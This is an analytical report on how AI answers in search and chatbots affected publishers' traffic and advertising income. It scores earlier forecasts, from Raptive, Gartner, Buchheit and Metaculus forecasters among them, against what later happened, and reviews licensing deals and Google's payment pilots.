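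Price rises can protect a publisher only while advertisers still want to advertise on websites. Magnite's figures suggest that advertisers are putting more of their new money into television. Evidence from early chatbot users is worse for publishers. A study by Padilla and colleagues, described in UCLA Anderson Review, followed 2,041 people in a US browsing panel who started using chatbots in 2023. They were shown significantly fewer display adverts, and the fall was mostly among people who shopped online a lot, the audience advertisers pay most to reach. The number of adverts in search results held steady. Firullo's study of similar records found no fall in search engine use, so the result needs confirming with more recent data.

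Other income gives large publishers more protection. In the third quarter of 2025, People Inc.'s digital revenue grew 9%, mainly because performance marketing revenue rose 38% and licensing revenue rose 24%, according to Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal*. By August 2026 the company was introducing digital subscriptions (Tobitt, 2026, *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'*). It also runs events and makes video series. Ziff Davis is putting more effort into video, apps and email.

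A one-person recipe blog usually has none of this. In the invented example below, a large publisher and a small blog each start with $100 of revenue and lose 40% of their visitors from Google.

| | Large publisher | Small blog |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts on its own site | $50 | $95 |
| Other revenue | $50 | $5 |
| Share of visits from Google | 30% | 60% |
| Fall in total visits | 12% | 24% |
| Change in advertising revenue per visit | +10% | None |
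| Growth in other revenue | 5% | None |
| Revenue afterwards | $100.90 | $77.20 |

If each costs $80 to run, the large publisher still makes about $21, while the blog goes from making $20 to losing almost $3. This is why a business can close after losing a quarter of its revenue. Profit can fall much faster than revenue at large companies too. At USA TODAY Co., revenue fell 7.4%, but adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and some other costs, fell 36%. The company responded with a programme to cut costs by $100 million a year, an option a blogger working alone doesn't have.

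Google has tried paying some food bloggers whose recipes it summarises. McCollum said the payments were "not nearly enough" to make up for their lost advertising revenue, according to PPC Land. Raptive estimates that food blogs would lose half their traffic if Google fully rolled out the recipe feature.

### Closures, sales and job cuts

Many people know about AI's effect on publishers through individual cases. In most of these cases, the owner or a manager blamed AI or search, and nobody outside the company has measured the cause.

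Xu and colleagues report that Stereogum, a music news site and Raptive client, attributed the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue to AI Overviews. They also report that The Planet D, a travel blog, shut down after its traffic fell 90% following the launch of AI Overviews. UCLA Anderson Review says that the blog lost half its traffic in 2024, shortly after the launch. Both figures can be right if traffic kept falling.

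The timing of The Planet D's first loss is consistent with AI Overviews being the cause, and travel advice is easy to summarise. But based on Agarwal and Sen's experiment, overviews would have cut the blog's traffic by only about half even if they had appeared on every search, far less than the 90% fall. The same calculation applies to Stereogum unless its advertisers also started paying less. Overviews may do more harm on phones, but both sites probably had other problems with Google.

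Website owners can be wrong about why they lost traffic. Jake Boly, who reviews workout shoes, told the Post that his Google traffic had fallen 96% in 2023 because people were reading Google's AI summary instead of visiting his site. Only volunteers could see those summaries then, so Google's ranking changes of September 2023 are a far more likely cause. UCLA Anderson Review mentions the closure of at least three businesses that Google had invited to a meeting for website owners in October 2024, and the ranking changes could also have contributed to those closures.

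Barbara Peng, the chief executive of Business Insider, said that cutting 21% of its staff in 2025 would help it "endure extreme traffic drops outside of our control". In the Wall Street Journal, Simonetti and Blunt presented this as part of an "AI armageddon" for news publishers, alongside search traffic falling by more than half at HuffPost and nearly as much at the Washington Post. Peng doesn't mention AI in the quote, and Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% from a starting point before ChatGPT existed.

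Vox Media began to sell parts of its business in May 2026 because of the "decimation of search traffic", a phrase quoted in UCLA Anderson Review. A year earlier Havlak, the publisher of its technology site The Verge, told NPR that much of the site's lost Google traffic had "lined up pretty clearly" with the rise of AI Overviews, Michigan Public reported. Havlak's account is better evidence than most because it came from someone who could see the site's own records. But the timing alone doesn't show how much of the loss came from AI Overviews and how much from ranking changes in the same months.

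The latest job cuts also have mixed causes. People Inc. is cutting 195 jobs as it moves away from search. Ziff Davis will reduce its workforce by 10% by the end of 2026, but it says AI now writes over 90% of the code changes its programmers submit, so it may need fewer people regardless of traffic.

### How good was the $2 billion estimate?

Raptive's estimate of a 25% traffic loss was a good forecast of what AI Overviews would do to sites that mostly answer questions. At the rate Xu and colleagues found for searches phrased as questions, overviews would reduce clicks by about 26%. The estimate was too low as a forecast of the total fall in search traffic for small publishers, who lost about 60% in two years in Chartbeat's data, though AI caused only part of that.

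The dollar figure is harder to judge because it depends on the $8 billion that Raptive's numbers imply. If that base is right and each visit still earns the same, losing a sixth of clicks costs publishers about $1.3 billion a year, and losing 26% costs about $2.1 billion. Rising ad prices would reduce both figures. Losses at the large companies make such totals believable. If the latest quarter is typical, Ziff Davis is losing about $62 million a year in advertising and performance marketing, and USA TODAY Co. about $47 million in indirect advertising. About nine such pairs of companies would together lose $1 billion, the point above which Raptive's forecast is closer than a forecast of no change. But both companies lost part of this revenue for other reasons.

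Raptive was right that publishers would lose advertising revenue, and AI Overviews were one of the main causes. It set no date, so its timing can't be judged. Its $2 billion was a reasonable guess at the yearly loss from AI Overviews alone, though probably too high if publishers can keep raising their prices. McCollum's later suggestion that $2 billion was at the very low end has less support, unless the figure also covers losses from Google's rankings and everything else that took readers away.

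## The expectation that AI companies would replace lost visits and income

Raptive's $2 billion estimate did not include anything that AI companies might give publishers in return. In 2023 and 2024, AI companies and some publishers expected links in chatbots' answers to bring publishers new readers, and fees for articles to bring them new income.

### Links, fees and a share of the adverts

On 13 December 2023, the day before the Wall Street Journal reported that publishers expected to lose Google traffic, OpenAI announced an agreement with Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild, Politico and Business Insider. ChatGPT would summarise the group's articles, including some paywalled ones, and link to the full versions. OpenAI predicted "new financial opportunities that support a sustainable future for journalism" in *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism*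 (2023).

Neither company published the price. In earlier deals with news companies, OpenAI had paid for two years' access, according to Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023), so publishers had reason to wonder how long such income would last. More agreements followed in 2024, including OpenAI's with Time and News Corp.

Perplexity, an AI search company, offered publishers a share of its advertising revenue instead of a fee. It planned to sell adverts among the follow-up questions it suggests to users, and to pay publishers whose articles it had cited. Its first partners included Time, Der Spiegel and Fortune. *Perplexity to share ad revenue with signed-up publishers after flurry of criticism* (Tobitt, 2024) quotes Dmitry Shevelenko, the company's chief business officer, as saying in July 2024 that publishers had "nothing to lose". He had seen no sign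 that Perplexity took readers from news sites, and thought the payments would more than make up for any loss.

Shevelenko also told VentureBeat (2024) that it would be "very painful" for Google to do the same, whereas Perplexity was only starting its advertising business. This applies Buchheit's dilemma to publishers. Google did refuse at first. Fortune (2024) reported that when Google extended adverts in AI Overviews to all US users of its mobile app in October 2024, a spokesperson said it would not share the revenue with the publishers cited there.

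None of these statements included an amount, and Perplexity was too small to replace much of the lost visits or income. It answered about 250 million questions in the month before the launch, while Google handled roughly 1,700 times as many searches. The hopes can still be tested by comparing what publishers received with what they lost.

### How far chatbot visits would have to grow

Chartbeat found that ChatGPT's referrals to publishers more than tripled in a year. But all AI chatbots together supplied less than 1% of page views across Chartbeat's network, while page views from Google Search fell by about a third.

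A site with a million page views a month, a fifth of them from search, would lose about 67,000 if a third of its search traffic disappeared. If chatbots now send it 10,000 page views, the full 1%, they would have to send 77,000 to make up the loss, nearly eight times as many. If they actually send 3,000, they would have to send 70,000, about 23 times as many.

Chatbot traffic tripled from 3,300 page views to 10,000, but the additional 6,700 replaced only a tenth of what the site lost from search. The table extends both trends, with search traffic falling by a third and chatbot traffic tripling every year.

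| Page views per month | Before | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From search | 200,000 | 133,000 | 89,000 | 59,000 |
| From chatbots | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Together | 203,000 | 143,000 | 119,000 | 149,000 |

On these assumptions, the site would recover fully in the fourth year. But tripling four years in a row is rare, and search referrals fell faster than assumed in Chartbeat's latest figures, by 40% in the year to July 2026.

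The number of people using chatbots also limits how many visits chatbots can send. After a one-third fall in Google's referrals, chatbots would have to send half as many visits as Google still does to replace those lost. OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search. Even if each of those requests produced as many visits as a Google search, ChatGPT would send only a fifth as many visits as Google.

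### Who clicks, and where they go

ChatGPT users click through to other websites much less often than people who search on Google. Shi and colleagues studied US desktop records from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never visited an outside website from it, compared with 9.6% of households that searched on Google.

The two groups might differ because some people click less in general, or because they use ChatGPT for tasks that don't need a website. The researchers compared the same household's use of both services, and a ChatGPT session was still 29 percentage points less likely than a Google search to lead to a visit. The gap also remained when they compared sessions during similar browsing, such as visits to reference sites or shops. They couldn't read people's questions, so this was only an indirect check on what people were trying to do.

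The panel recorded 31.5 million visits from Google and 168,000 from ChatGPT, or about five for every thousand from Google. The data predate much of ChatGPT's recent growth and exclude phones. Over the ten months, the share of ChatGPT sessions that included a visit rose from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7%.

Publishers that depend on advertising are badly placed to benefit from ChatGPT's referrals. Their share of those referrals was 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's, while the share was 13.1 points larger for reference sites and 8.8 points larger for sites offering online tools. People presumably still click when they need to use a tool or examine a source, which ChatGPT's answer can't do for them.

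One advantage for small sites is that ChatGPT spreads its referrals over more websites than Google does, while Google sends a disproportionate share to giants such as Reddit and Amazon. In Chartbeat's data, AI platforms sent news sites the most page views in total but fewer per article than specialist sites, at 4.8 compared with 10.6 for home and garden sites and 8.6 for health sites. But AI answers can easily summarise home and health advice, so some of the sites that gain the most visits from chatbots have probably lost far more from search.

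### Licensing fees go to the largest groups

The biggest reported sum is OpenAI's payment to News Corp of more than $250 million over five years. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) presents it alongside the other ways AI companies now pay, described in a guide from Prebid, an organisation that makes advertising software.

Spread evenly, that is about $12.5 million a quarter. News Corp's News Media division made a profit of $18 million in the quarter to September 2026, so the fee is large relative to newspaper profits. The comparison is inexact because the fee also covers The Wall Street Journal, which belongs to another division. A licence fee adds more to profit than the same amount of advertising would, since the publisher has already paid to produce the articles.

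Growth in licensing kept digital revenue from falling at People Inc., and licensing supplied roughly a fifth of that revenue in the third quarter of 2026. AI companies paid only part of the licensing income, because some of it came from Apple News, an app for reading articles.

A deal doesn't protect every title it covers. Business Insider cut jobs in 2025 even though it was part of the Axel Springer agreement.

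Most publishers have no such contract. Direct deals go mostly to the largest groups, while small sites, which lost the largest share of their search traffic, have to rely on more automatic arrangements. For example, Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up, lets a site charge AI crawlers $0.001 or more for each page they collect. The publisher can check each charge against its own visitor records. But an AI company that saves a copy of the page pays only once, however many answers it later generates from that copy, and Cloudflare hasn't named any crawlers that pay.

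At the minimum price, a million paid page requests bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its share. The hypothetical gardening site described at the start lost 8,000 search visits a month, worth $160. To replace that income, it would need 160,000 paid requests a month, or five for every visit it still receives. It could charge more, but an AI company that finds the price too high can probably get gardening advice from another site.

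### What became of Perplexity's offer

A year after Perplexity launched the programme, its head of publisher partnerships, Jessica Chan, confirmed that publishers had received cheques but wouldn't disclose their value. "It's not a humongous number yet," she said in Digiday's *How Perplexity’s new revenue model works*. She said the company was holding back on adverts to avoid annoying its users.

In August 2025 Perplexity announced a second plan, Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription that would give publishers 80% of the revenue, with an initial pool of $42.5 million. Publishers would earn money when people visited their sites in Perplexity's browser, when its answers cited them and when its AI assistant used their pages to complete a task. Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025) pointed out that the product would need many subscribers before publishers earned much.

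Each subscriber would bring publishers $4 a month, so Comet Plus alone would need about 885,000 subscribers for a year to pay out the full $42.5 million pool. Perplexity could also use money from its more expensive subscriptions, but it declined to say how many people used the browser. The pool, which all the participants would share, is less than the roughly $47 million a year that one of them, USA TODAY Co., is losing in indirect advertising.

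Perplexity then began phasing out adverts at the end of 2025 because it worried that they would reduce trust in its answers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026). This removed the income that it had promised in 2024 to share with publishers. Publishers may have had nothing to lose by joining, as Shevelenko said, but the programme depended on an advertising business that Perplexity had barely started and soon gave up.

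### Google begins to pay

Google now pays publishers through two separate pilots, one of which is for news. Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* named the first partners, including The Guardian, El País and The Washington Post, and said they would help test features such as AI summaries on their Google News pages. Google pays the partners for extra rights to display their articles and for delivering the articles in special formats. The pilot had more than 200 publications by June 2026, according to Erickson in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*. By October, Google put the number at about 400 publishers, Abu-Fadel reports.

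Google hasn't said what it pays the publishers in its pilot. PPC Land criticised the pilot for choosing major publishers but not smaller outlets whose traffic problems are as bad or worse.

The other pilot is closer to what publishers hoped for in 2023, because Google pays websites when their content contributes to its AI answers. About 100 publishers take part, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. They see a monthly payment in Search Console, but no explanation of how Google calculated it. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that small and medium-sized publishers have been keener on the program than large ones. Davies and Guaglione also quote a description of it as "quite black box", and report that critics see a "legal fig leaf", something that looks like payment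 without amounting to much.

Most of the known payments support the critics. *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises what participants told The Information. Several small and medium-sized publishers received payments equal to about 0.1% of their advertising revenue, and some smaller sites earned less than $1,000 over several months. One publisher has received between $50,000 and $60,000, and another is on course for more than $1 million a year. Sites about anime and gaming tend to earn more, perhaps because fewer other pages can answer the same questions.

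The gardening site earns $640 a month from adverts after its losses, so a payment of 0.1% of that would be 64 cents a month. Publishers can't plan around even a good payment while Google alone decides which contributions count and what they are worth. But the sample is tiny, and Google calls the scheme an early test, so later payments could be quite different.

### The right to say no

Publishers could ask for more if they could credibly refuse to let AI companies use their pages. For years they could use a setting called Google-Extended to stop Google from training its Gemini models on their pages, but it didn't cover AI answers in search. On 3 June 2026, the day of the CMA's order, Google began testing a control for those answers. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* explains that a site can opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode without affecting its ranking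 in ordinary results. Google started with some UK sites and has since widened access.

A site that opts out gets no visits from the AI features. MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* calls the choice difficult because AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion monthly users. But the traffic at stake is often small, since in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, only about 7% of clicks on searches with overviews went to links inside them.

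The control's greater weakness is that opting out doesn't remove the overview. Google can write one from other websites, and the publisher's ordinary listing still appears underneath it, where fewer people click. Opting out would restore a recipe site's traffic only if most recipe sites did it together, and any site that stayed in would then have the overview's links almost to itself. A newspaper with an exclusive story has more power, at least until other sites repeat it.

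US courts haven't strengthened publishers' position. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed antitrust claims against Google from Chegg and from Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, and rejected a proposed class action from newspapers in Arkansas. The European Commission is still investigating whether publishers can refuse to let Google use their work for AI without losing their place in search, and whether Google should compensate them.

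### How much the AI companies replaced

Optimists in 2023 and 2024 correctly predicted that AI companies would send readers to publishers and pay for articles. Most gave no amounts or dates, so their forecasts can be judged only as a claim that these visits and payments would offset a substantial part of publishers' losses. Visits from chatbots fell short of that, replacing at most about a tenth of the search traffic that a typical site in Chartbeat's network lost in 2025.

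How much lost income AI companies have replaced depends on the publisher's size. Licensing has covered a meaningful part of the losses at a few large companies, such as People Inc. For small publishers, a forecast of no replacement income would have been more accurate. If the gardening site got 1% of its visits from chatbots and the usual payment from Google's pilot, it would earn about $7 a month from AI companies, compared with the $160 it lost.

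## Which forecasts did best, and which early signs were informative

The table gives each forecast's result on the four tests, with the main reason. "None" means that the forecaster gave no size or date.

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Date | Cause | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchheit, 2022: AI totally disrupts Google within two years | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right | Google added AI answers itself and earned more from search |
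| Seer Interactive, 2023: ChatGPT won't kill Google | Right | None | None | Right | Google used its reach to spread AI answers |
| Chegg's investors, 2023: future profits halve | Right | Too small | None | Right | Revenue fell 65% in two years |
| Musk, 2023: "death by LLM" for Stack Overflow | Right | Right for the forum | None | Mostly right | Questions fell 98%, though company revenue rose |
| Stack Overflow, 2023: AI brings more questions | Wrong | None | None | Wrong | Questions fell 41% that year |
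| The Atlantic, 2023: a full AI answer means a lost visit | Right | Too large | None | Right | AI answers cut clicks by about 40%, not 100% |
| Agile SEO, 2023: clients lose 18% to 64% of search visits | Right | Right at the low end | None | Right | Two errors in its click estimates partly cancelled out |
| AI companies, 2023–24: links and fees make up for losses | Right | Far too large | None | Partly right | Chatbots replaced at most a tenth of lost search traffic |
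| Gartner, 2023: brands' unpaid search traffic halves by 2028 | Right so far | Open | Open | Right so far | AI answers reduce clicks |
| Publishers, 2023: 20% to 40% of Google traffic lost | Right | Depends on when you check | None | Partly right | AI Overviews explain only part of the fall |
| Gartner, 2024: search volume falls 25% by 2026 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Mostly wrong | People kept searching on Google |
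| Raptive, 2024: up to $2 billion a year lost | Right | About right | None | Partly right | Its 25% traffic estimate was good, but it didn't explain the dollar figure |
| Google, 2024: links in AI Overviews get more clicks | Wrong for websites as a whole | None | None | Wrong | Two experiments found fewer clicks |
| Media leaders, 2026: search traffic falls 43% in three years | Right so far | Open | Open | Open | The fall has been faster than they expected |

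Two of these forecasts are still open. Of the other twelve, eight were right about direction, but none of the eight had a deadline. That made them easier to get right, because they could not fail by a set date. Of the twelve, only Buchheit's forecast and Gartner's forecast for 2026 had deadlines, and both were wrong about direction too.

Vague forecasts may also get more credit than they deserve. "Death by LLM" would have looked right whether Stack Overflow's questions had fallen 80% or the company had closed.

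Raptive's forecast that AI Overviews would cut traffic by 25% was the best numerical estimate if overviews appear on about 65% of the searches that lead to its clients' sites. If they appear on 41%, the loss is about 17%, and Raptive's forecast was about 50% too high.

### Two forecasts against no change

Only some of the forecasts contain enough numbers to score. In the next table, the error is the gap in percentage points between the change a forecaster predicted and the change that happened. For the publishers, who predicted a range, the error is measured from its midpoint, 30%.

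| Forecast | Measure | Actual change | Forecast's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, −25% | All Google searches, if the total grew 10% | +10% | 35 | 10 |
| Gartner, −25% | Google searches outside AI Mode, if the total stayed flat | −7% | 18 | 7 |
| Gartner, −25% | Google searches with no AI answer at all, if the total stayed flat | −22% | 3 | 22 |
| Gartner, −25% | Searches per US desktop user, October 2024 to October 2025 | −15% | 10 | 15 |
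| Publishers, −20% to −40% | Median member of a US trade body, year to May–June 2025 | −10% | 20 | 10 |
| Publishers, −20% to −40% | Chartbeat's sites, May 2023 to November 2025 | −21% | 9 | 21 |
| Publishers, −20% to −40% | Chartbeat's sites, July 2024 to July 2026 | −52% | 22 | 52 |

Gartner's forecast is more accurate than a forecast of no change on two of the four measures, but both are favourable to Gartner. One uses the broadest definition of AI search, and the other starts at the election-year peak. On the two fairer measures, Gartner's error is at least two and a half times that of the no-change forecast.

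The accuracy of the publishers' forecast depends on when it is checked. In mid-2025 its error was twice that of a no-change forecast, but by mid-2026 it was less than half that of a no-change forecast. The publishers looked too pessimistic in mid-2025, when the 10% loss was below their range. They looked accurate by November 2025, when the 21% loss was just inside it, and too optimistic by July 2026, when the 52% loss was above it.

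Some of this reversal came from better data. Chartbeat's later figures imply that search traffic fell about 20% in the year to July 2025, although the data published that summer made it look stable. By the later figures, the publishers' forecast was already more accurate in mid-2025, with an error of 10 points compared with 20 for a forecast of no change.

### Signs that helped

The most useful early evidence came from people who ran real searches in Google's test version and recorded what appeared, because they were studying the product that would cause the losses. Agile and Raptive did this for their clients' search terms, though they still had to guess how often people would click.

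These tests were better at showing which sites were at risk than at predicting the size of the loss. Google launched AI Overviews on far fewer searches than SGE had covered, which nobody outside the company could have known in 2023. Lists of the sites that AI answers cite also go out of date quickly. Abu-Fadel reports that, according to Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA, a global association of news publishers, the sources AI tools cite most have kept changing, from Wikipedia to Reddit and YouTube.

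Another informative sign was how easily an AI answer could replace what a site offered. Stack Overflow and Chegg, whose users mostly wanted one correct answer, declined much more than Wikipedia or Reddit. In Fractl's consumer survey, 32% of people said they had replaced Google with AI for how-to guides and 29% for health information, compared with 16% for news and 10% for finding local businesses.

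How easily AI could replace a site was harder to judge at the time than it looks in hindsight. In early 2023 Wikipedia seemed about as easy to replace as Stack Overflow. Fractl found that searches comparing products were declining faster than simple informational searches, which marketers had expected AI to take first. Early counts of new activity were more reliable than judgments about what AI could replace. New posts on Stack Overflow fell by a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, and Chegg noticed a problem with new customers while most existing subscribers were still paying.

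The sign that forecasters most often misread was an established company's power to change what its users see. Google showed AI answers to everyone in the US without asking them to sign up, download anything or change a habit. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on the effect of such defaults. Requiring people to choose a search engine barely raised Bing's share, but many Google users whose default was switched to Bing did not switch back, which suggests that people often don't pay attention to which search engine they use.

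In the same experiment, Google users who were paid to try Bing came to think better of it, and many wanted to keep using it. So Google's lead doesn't come only from better results. The researchers estimate that Bing's share would double if people faced no obstacles to switching, which would still leave it far behind Google.

Antin understood that defaults matter, since he thought searches could fall 25% if Apple changed what iPhone owners see. But Google could also change its own results page and had a strong reason to. Buchheit's failure to foresee this in 2022 is more excusable than Gartner's, because Google had not yet shown that it would risk its advertising income. By the time of Gartner's forecast, Google was already testing AI answers in search.

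Buchheit and Antin both cited older companies that had lost their position, with Buchheit choosing the Yellow Pages and Antin reminding Kantrowitz that AOL had once been the main way to get on the internet. Seer's review cited an incumbent that survived, Instagram, which added Stories after Snapchat became popular. There are precedents for both outcomes, so it matters more whether the older company can offer the new product to its existing users. Google could do so by adding a summary to its results page, whereas the publisher of a printed directory couldn't quickly turn it into a search engine.

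### Signs that misled

Counts of chatbot users misled people in both directions. They measure how many people have taken up a product but not what those people have stopped doing. Some forecasters concluded that Google was in trouble when ChatGPT reached a million users, and then 100 million, but most ChatGPT users kept using Google.

When ChatGPT's growth paused, others concluded that the threat had passed. Quartz's *ChatGPT might rule the AI chatbots — but it can't beat Google Search* reported that Google's market share had risen to 91.1% in June 2024 while visits to ChatGPT's website fell 12%. The article was right that ChatGPT wouldn't overtake Google soon, but one month's fall in visits was poor evidence for that, and ChatGPT later grew enormously.

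Surveys of people's intentions were also weak predictors. Many of the consumers who told Gartner in 2023 that they expected to use AI search probably did see AI answers, because Google showed them to everyone, but knowing this in advance didn't help anyone predict clicks. Questions about trust have the same weakness. In Fractl's 2026 survey, 70% of respondents were using AI more than they had a year earlier, although only 20% trusted it more than traditional search and 46% trusted traditional search more.

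Bing's chatbot launch attracted a lot of attention but barely changed Bing's market share. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Gained Less Than 1% Market Share Since Adding Bing Chat* (2024) cites figures from StatCounter, a web analytics company, that put Bing at 3.4% of the world market at the end of 2023, up by less than one percentage point since ChatGPT's release. The launch did show that a search engine could write answers from current web pages, which some doubters had thought too expensive, but it was a poor guide to which company would benefit.

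Google's share of the search market was no early sign of publishers' traffic losses, because Google can keep its share of searches while sending fewer people to websites. MPG ONE's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)*, which averages StatCounter's monthly data, puts Google at 89.92% in 2025 and 90.42% in the first nine months of 2026. Over the same period, publishers in Chartbeat's network were losing a large part of their Google traffic.

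Share prices gave mixed signals. Investors were right to sell Chegg's shares in May 2023. Two years later they sold Alphabet's because Apple reported fewer Safari searches, but Google's search revenue kept growing. Perhaps investors did better with Chegg because it had reported the problem itself, whereas with Alphabet they reacted to one month's searches in another company's browser.

### What forecasters expected on Metaculus

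Metaculus is a website that combines people's forecasts on precisely worded questions. Several of these questions concerned the market shares of Google and Bing. Unlike most of the forecasts in the table, each had a date and either a threshold or a quantity.

In January 2023, a Metaculus user asked what Bing's share of the search engine market would be that December (andyrosa, 2023, *What will be the search engine market share of Bing*). The 74 forecasters settled on 3.17%, and the actual share was 3.37%. The small error is limited evidence of early foresight, because Metaculus normally displays the latest combined forecast, and by the end people had already seen most of the year's figures.

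Metaculus' *Will Bing's search engine market share be at least 5%* (2023) asked about March 2024. The 225 forecasters ended at a probability of 0.5%, and the answer was no. Their score over the whole life of the question was 63.8, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and complete certainty in the right answer scores 100. Someone who had given Bing a 22% chance throughout would have scored about the same (100 × (1 + log₂ 0.78) ≈ 64). Since the final forecast was far lower, forecasters must at some point have thought that Bing had a better than one-in-five chance.

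Forecasters also took the possibility of a large drop in Google's search share seriously at first. The combined forecast on Metaculus' *Will Google's search market share drop below 85% in 2025?* (2025) was 15% when about 1,300 people had taken part. By November, the forecast on the question, written by RyanBeck (2025), had fallen to 1%. Google's average share for the year was almost five points above the threshold.

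That doesn't make 15% a bad forecast. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 15% chance happen about 15% of the time, and checking that takes dozens of unrelated questions. Questions about Google and Bing are related, because a single event, such as a wave of people leaving Google, would decide most of them.

The closest thing to a test of Buchheit's "total disruption" was PhilippSchoenegger's (2023) question, *Will Alphabet’s (GOOG) market capitalisation fall below $1 Trillion by 2025?* It opened less than two weeks after Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot, and the answer was no. Metaculus' *When will Google be supplanted as the top search engine* (2024) is still open, with a median forecast of 2041 from only 14 people.

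The questions that have closed don't show whether the forecasters could have spotted a big change, because someone who always predicted little change would have done well on them. The questions were also about market share, and a publisher could not have predicted lost readers from even a perfect forecast of Google's share.

Search professionals had a similar record. Search Engine Roundtable's *Survey Says SEO Think Microsoft will Gain Less Than 5% Market Share* (2023) reported a February 2023 Twitter poll of about 560 people, in which 60% expected the new Bing to take no more than 5% of the market from Google within a year. The majority was right, although one in ten expected Bing to take more than 20%. In a different poll a year later, almost 40% expected search volume to fall by at least 25%. The two polls may have had different respondents, but as a group they judged one competitor better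 than they judged a whole technology.

### Where the overconfidence came from

When a forecaster doesn't explain a number, nobody can correct it as conditions change. Raptive could cut its traffic estimate from 66% to 25% because it knew which searches produced an AI answer. Gartner's 25% forecast came from an internal debate, so when Google launched its own AI answers three months later, readers couldn't work out how to adjust the forecast.

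Readers still treated Gartner's forecast as a measurement. Fractl notes that the trade press and marketing agencies' presentations cited it. On the day of the forecast, Danny Goodwin warned in Search Engine Land's *Will traffic from search engines fall 25% by 2026?* that analyst firms rarely get called out because "people rarely go back and check". His example was Gartner's earlier prediction that half of consumers would limit or abandon social media by 2025, which the firm later softened. Goodwin checked the search forecast himself in 2026, in the study with Fractl, but the study's 29% figure didn't measure a fall in searches.

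Several forecasts also depended on a single cause. Buchheit's required Google's advertising business to hold Google back, and Gartner's required people to move to a different product. Publishers expected AI answers to take their readers. They did lose readers, but much of the loss had other causes. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that AI isn't the root cause of publishers' problems, and that direct visits and searches for publishers' names had been falling for some time. Chartbeat has since reported growth in direct visits across its network, so this isn't true of every publisher. But the publishers' forecast was more likely to come true because several things could reduce their total traffic. Gartner's forecast for 2028 has the same advantage, since AI answers on any search engine or chatbot could reduce a brand's traffic.

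Uncertain forecasts looked firm when they were published without a range. Gartner's 25% figure combined rough probabilities of events that might never happen, such as a decision by Apple. A list of those events and their probabilities would have been more useful than a single number to someone planning an advertising budget. Agile did publish a range, but 18% to 64% is so wide that a client could hardly plan around it either.

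A forecaster's stake in the result is harder to use as a warning sign. Gartner's press release also advertised a conference for technology marketers the following month. Agile sold recovery services, Raptive wanted compensation, and Google wanted publishers and regulators to stay calm. Yet Raptive's traffic estimate was among the best and Google's claim was among the worst. Interested parties often have the best data, so a more useful test is whether they published enough for an outsider to repeat the calculation. Raptive did this for its traffic estimate but not for its dollar estimate, and Google still hasn't done it for its claim about clicks.

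### Writing a forecast off when its date passes

Google's search business was growing when the two years Buchheit had forecast ended in December 2024, but later events suggest he was not entirely wrong. In October 2026 Google said that AI Mode searches earned less than ordinary ones. Alphabet's shares fell about 12.6% the next day, losing nearly $500 billion in market value (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*).

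Buchheit's deadline was wrong, but his reasoning about money is still worth taking seriously. The loss on Alphabet's shareholdings explains only part of its disappointing profit. Huamani (2026) reports in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* that the loss cost 55 cents a share. Adding it back gives $2.67, still well below the $3.01 that analysts expected. An investor she quotes said that in a market worried about AI eating into Google's main business, people need to see search revenue growing faster.

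In a smaller example, the Metaculus question about whether Bing would have a 5% share in March 2024 ended in a clear no, but Bing averaged 4.85% in the first nine months of 2026, according to MPG ONE. Someone who had predicted 5% "eventually" would look nearly right. Missed deadlines have to count, because if Buchheit's "year or two" could restart every time it ran out, no evidence could ever count against his forecast. A fair reviewer would mark the original forecast wrong at its deadline, then ask anyone who still believes the argument for a new date.

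Announcements that the danger is over can also come too early. The August 2025 report that search traffic was stable held up only until the next quarter. In 2026 Seer Interactive studied 5.47 million search queries and found that click-through rates had stopped falling in January and February, which it took as a sign that the worst might be over. That conclusion may hold up better, because search's share of North American publishers' page views has also been fairly steady since the start of 2026. But nine months is a short time, and Google is still moving people into AI Mode.

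### Short run and long run

The publishers' forecast of 20% to 40% was too high for the first year after AI Overviews launched and too low by the end of the second. This fits a saying often credited to the futurist Roy Amara, that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Google roughly doubled the share of searches with an overview between mid-2025 and early 2026, which explains the delay.

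Stack Overflow doesn't fit the idea that people underestimate a new technology's effects only in the long run. Its own forecasters underestimated AI's effect from the start, and questions were already falling sharply in the months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers could switch to ChatGPT on the first day, without waiting for Google to introduce anything. Chegg's investors also underestimated AI's effect within only two or three years.

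Gartner's forecast for 2026 fits the first half of the saying, but search volume would have to fall a long way for the second half to come true. The saying isn't much help to forecasters because it doesn't specify when the short run ends. In these cases, it was more useful to ask who controlled how quickly people encountered the new product. The effect came early where users could switch on their own, and otherwise its timing depended on Google's decisions.

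### The forecasts nobody remembers

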